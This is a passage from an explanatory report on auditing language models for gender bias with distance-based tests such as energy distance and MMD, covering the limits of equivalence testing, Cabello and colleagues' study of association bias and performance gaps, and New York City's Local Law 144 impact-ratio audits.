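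The more reliable test uses the triangle inequality, which implies that the true MMD can't exceed the MMD between the two samples plus the distance from each sample to its own population. The test estimates the last two distances by resampling, and declares equivalence only if the total, with an allowance for chance, is below θ. A version based on a normal approximation has more power, but can declare equivalence too often when θ is small.

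Establishing equivalence takes a lot of data. Suppose two groups receive answers from the same distribution, and the embeddings vary in many directions. With the distance kernel, the resampling test needs about 1,200 answers per group to show that the energy distance is below 1% of the average distance between answers. For a margin of 0.1%, it needs about 12,000. The reversed version of Dette and Kroll's test also needed larger samples in their simulations.

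Liu and Gandy offer a way to choose θ from the data by setting it to the smallest difference that a test could detect with a given power. This is a poor rule for a fairness audit, because an auditor who collects fewer answers gets a wider margin.

Another approach keeps closeness as the null hypothesis but allows some tolerance. *Are Two Datasets Close Enough With Statistical Significance?* (2025) tests whether a kernel distance is at most ε, and recommends reading a failure to reject as "within tolerance". That reading is too lenient for an audit, because a test on a small sample can fail to reject even when the distance is far above ε. Liu and Gandy make the same objection to tests of this form.

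Even a successful equivalence test is evidence only that the groups are close under the chosen distance. In the earlier two-clump example, the energy distance was about 0.01% of the average distance between answers, so those two very different groups would count as equivalent under either margin above.

### Harmful, neutral and wanted differences

Users may want a model's responses to depend on gender. A reference letter for Mary should say "she", and advice on abdominal pain should be different for a man than for a woman who could be pregnant. Other differences hardly matter, such as Llama opening more replies to women with "Dear". Suggesting a lower salary target to one gender for the same job is harmful. Any of these differences can lead the test to reject independence, and the ones users want may well produce the largest energy distance because they change the most words.

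Energy distance also doesn't show which group is worse off. Swapping the labels "women" and "men" leaves it unchanged, so a model that recommends $5,000 less for women can have the same energy distance as one that recommends $5,000 less for men.

People can agree on an audit's results and still disagree about whether the model should use group averages to advise individuals. In Born and colleagues' study, for example, the models ranked parental leave higher for women. One defense is that women may value leave more on average. But the user in the experiment said nothing about children, and advice that is reasonable for one person can steer a whole group away from pay when millions receive it.

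Independence can be harmful too. A chatbot that gave every patient the same advice on abdominal pain would pass the test while putting some women at risk. To detect this, an auditor has to measure how good the advice is for each group as well as whether it differs.

### Association bias and performance gaps

Cabello, Jørgensen and Søgaard (2023), in *On the Independence of Association Bias and Empirical Fairness in Language Models*, argue against the common assumption among researchers that a model with biased representations will also perform worse for the groups concerned. They use "association bias" for systematic differences in how a model encodes words for different groups, such as placing "man" closer than "woman" to "doctor", and "empirical fairness" for equal performance for users from different groups.

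They illustrate the difference with an imaginary country where people from the north, east, west and south share a language of seven words. Southerners often use "northern" as a complaint, but northerners never use the word. A sentiment classifier trained on this data associates "northern" with negative feelings. If a developer removes the association, northerners gain nothing because they never write the word. The classifier may perform worse for southerners, because it no longer learns anything from a word that makes up a quarter of what they write. Removing bias about one group can therefore reduce performance for another.

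Cabello and colleagues then tested 13 language models, including versions of BERT and RoBERTa. They used three measures of bias, each based on associations between gender and occupations. They measured the performance gap by comparing how well each model predicted the words women and men had chosen to fill blanks in sentences. They report no correlation between bias and the performance gap. RoBERTa-base, for example, was among the most biased models on one measure but had the smallest performance gap on another.

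The evidence is weaker than the title suggests. The published scores allow six correlations between the size of a bias and the size of a gap, and five of them lie between −0.15 and 0.19. The sixth is 0.61, with larger gaps in models that score as more biased on one association measure, but it would not be significant after correction for six comparisons. With only 13 models, though, a test would miss a true correlation of 0.5 more than half the time. The experiment therefore doesn't show that bias and performance are usually unrelated, although the thought experiment proves that they can be.

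A distance-based audit tests whether embeddings differ between groups of users. Association bias is related but different, because it concerns how a model encodes words about those groups. Of the evidence Cabello and colleagues cite, the closest to such an audit is a study by Shen and colleagues, which found no correlation between performance gaps and how easily a classifier could detect an author's attributes from a model's representations.

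Later results are mixed on whether stronger dependence goes with larger performance gaps. In the 2025 chest X-ray audit, patients' sex was easier to recover from the embeddings than their age, but performance varied more with age. By contrast, Shi and colleagues' penalty on dependence reduced the gap in true-positive rates in all four benchmark comparisons described earlier. Their penalty targeted separation, which implies equal true-positive rates, so the link between dependence and performance is strongest when an auditor tests independence within each true label. Career advice has no true label, so the auditor has to assess its quality some other way.

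### From a rejection to the answers behind it

One can reply to these objections that a distributional test is only a screen for finding prompts where the model treats groups differently, and that people then read and judge the answers. This is a good use of the test, but with large samples it can reject for nearly every prompt, which doesn't help anyone decide what to read. An auditor with large samples should rank prompts by an unbiased estimate of energy distance rather than by p-value. A low-ranked prompt may still be a problem, because a harmful difference can have a small energy distance.

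The auditor can also rank the answers to a prompt. Liu and Gandy define MMD as the largest difference in group averages that any function of limited size can produce. For energy distance, the function that achieves this maximum is, up to a constant and a scale, a simple score:

s(z) = (average distance from z to the men's answers) − (average distance from z to the women's answers).

A high score means that an answer is typical of those given to women and unusual among those given to men. The average score of the women's answers minus that of the men's equals the energy distance, so each answer's score measures its contribution. In the earlier four-point example, the women's answers at 0 and 1 score 3 and 2, and the men's answers at 2 and 5 score 0 and −3. The group averages are 2.5 and −1.5, and their difference is 4, the energy distance. The auditor would start by reading the answers at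 0 and 5, which have the highest and lowest scores.

Readers will find some pattern in the extreme answers even when there is only noise, so any pattern they notice is a hypothesis. The auditor should turn it into a measurement, such as the recommended salary or the rank of parental leave, and test it on new answers. Rerunning the energy test with names and pronouns masked also helps, as suggested earlier for the essay feedback.

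The search can still miss a harmful difference if another difference dominates the scores. If a model uses the right pronouns but also recommends lower salaries to women, the answers with the most extreme scores might differ mainly in pronouns. Masking also helps with this problem, as does measuring known risks such as salary directly, regardless of the screen's result.

### What bias rules measure

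Existing bias rules apply to decisions rather than embeddings. New York City's Local Law 144 bars employers from using an automated hiring tool unless it has had a bias audit within the past year. The New York City Public Advocate's *Artificially Inevitable* (2026) describes it as the first law of its kind in the country. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) sets out the required calculations in its *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023), and the rule took effect on July 5, 2023 (DCWP, *Automated Employment Decision Tools (Updated)*).

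For a tool that selects candidates, the auditor calculates each group's impact ratio by dividing its selection rate by the highest group's rate. In the rule's example, the tool selects 667 of 1,390 men and 555 of 1,181 women, which gives women an impact ratio of 0.979. For a tool that gives scores, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the median of the whole sample instead of the selection rate. The auditor calculates the ratios for sex, for race and ethnicity, and for combinations of them. The employer publishes the results, but the rule sets no minimum ratio.

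An energy test can't replace this calculation, because selection rates can be very unequal even when the energy distance is small. The ratios can also miss disparities, because a group can have the same share of scores above the median as everyone else but far fewer at the top. Pooling different jobs can hide a disparity too, just as pooling different questions can hide a difference in a chatbot's answers.

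Dunham (2026), in *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair*, reports a Stanford study of 4 million applications for 1,700 positions, all screened by one vendor's system. Pooled results looked balanced but hid large differences between positions. When the researchers applied the four-fifths rule to each position separately, they found that 26% of Black applicants and 15% of Asian applicants had applied for at least one position where the system disadvantaged their group.
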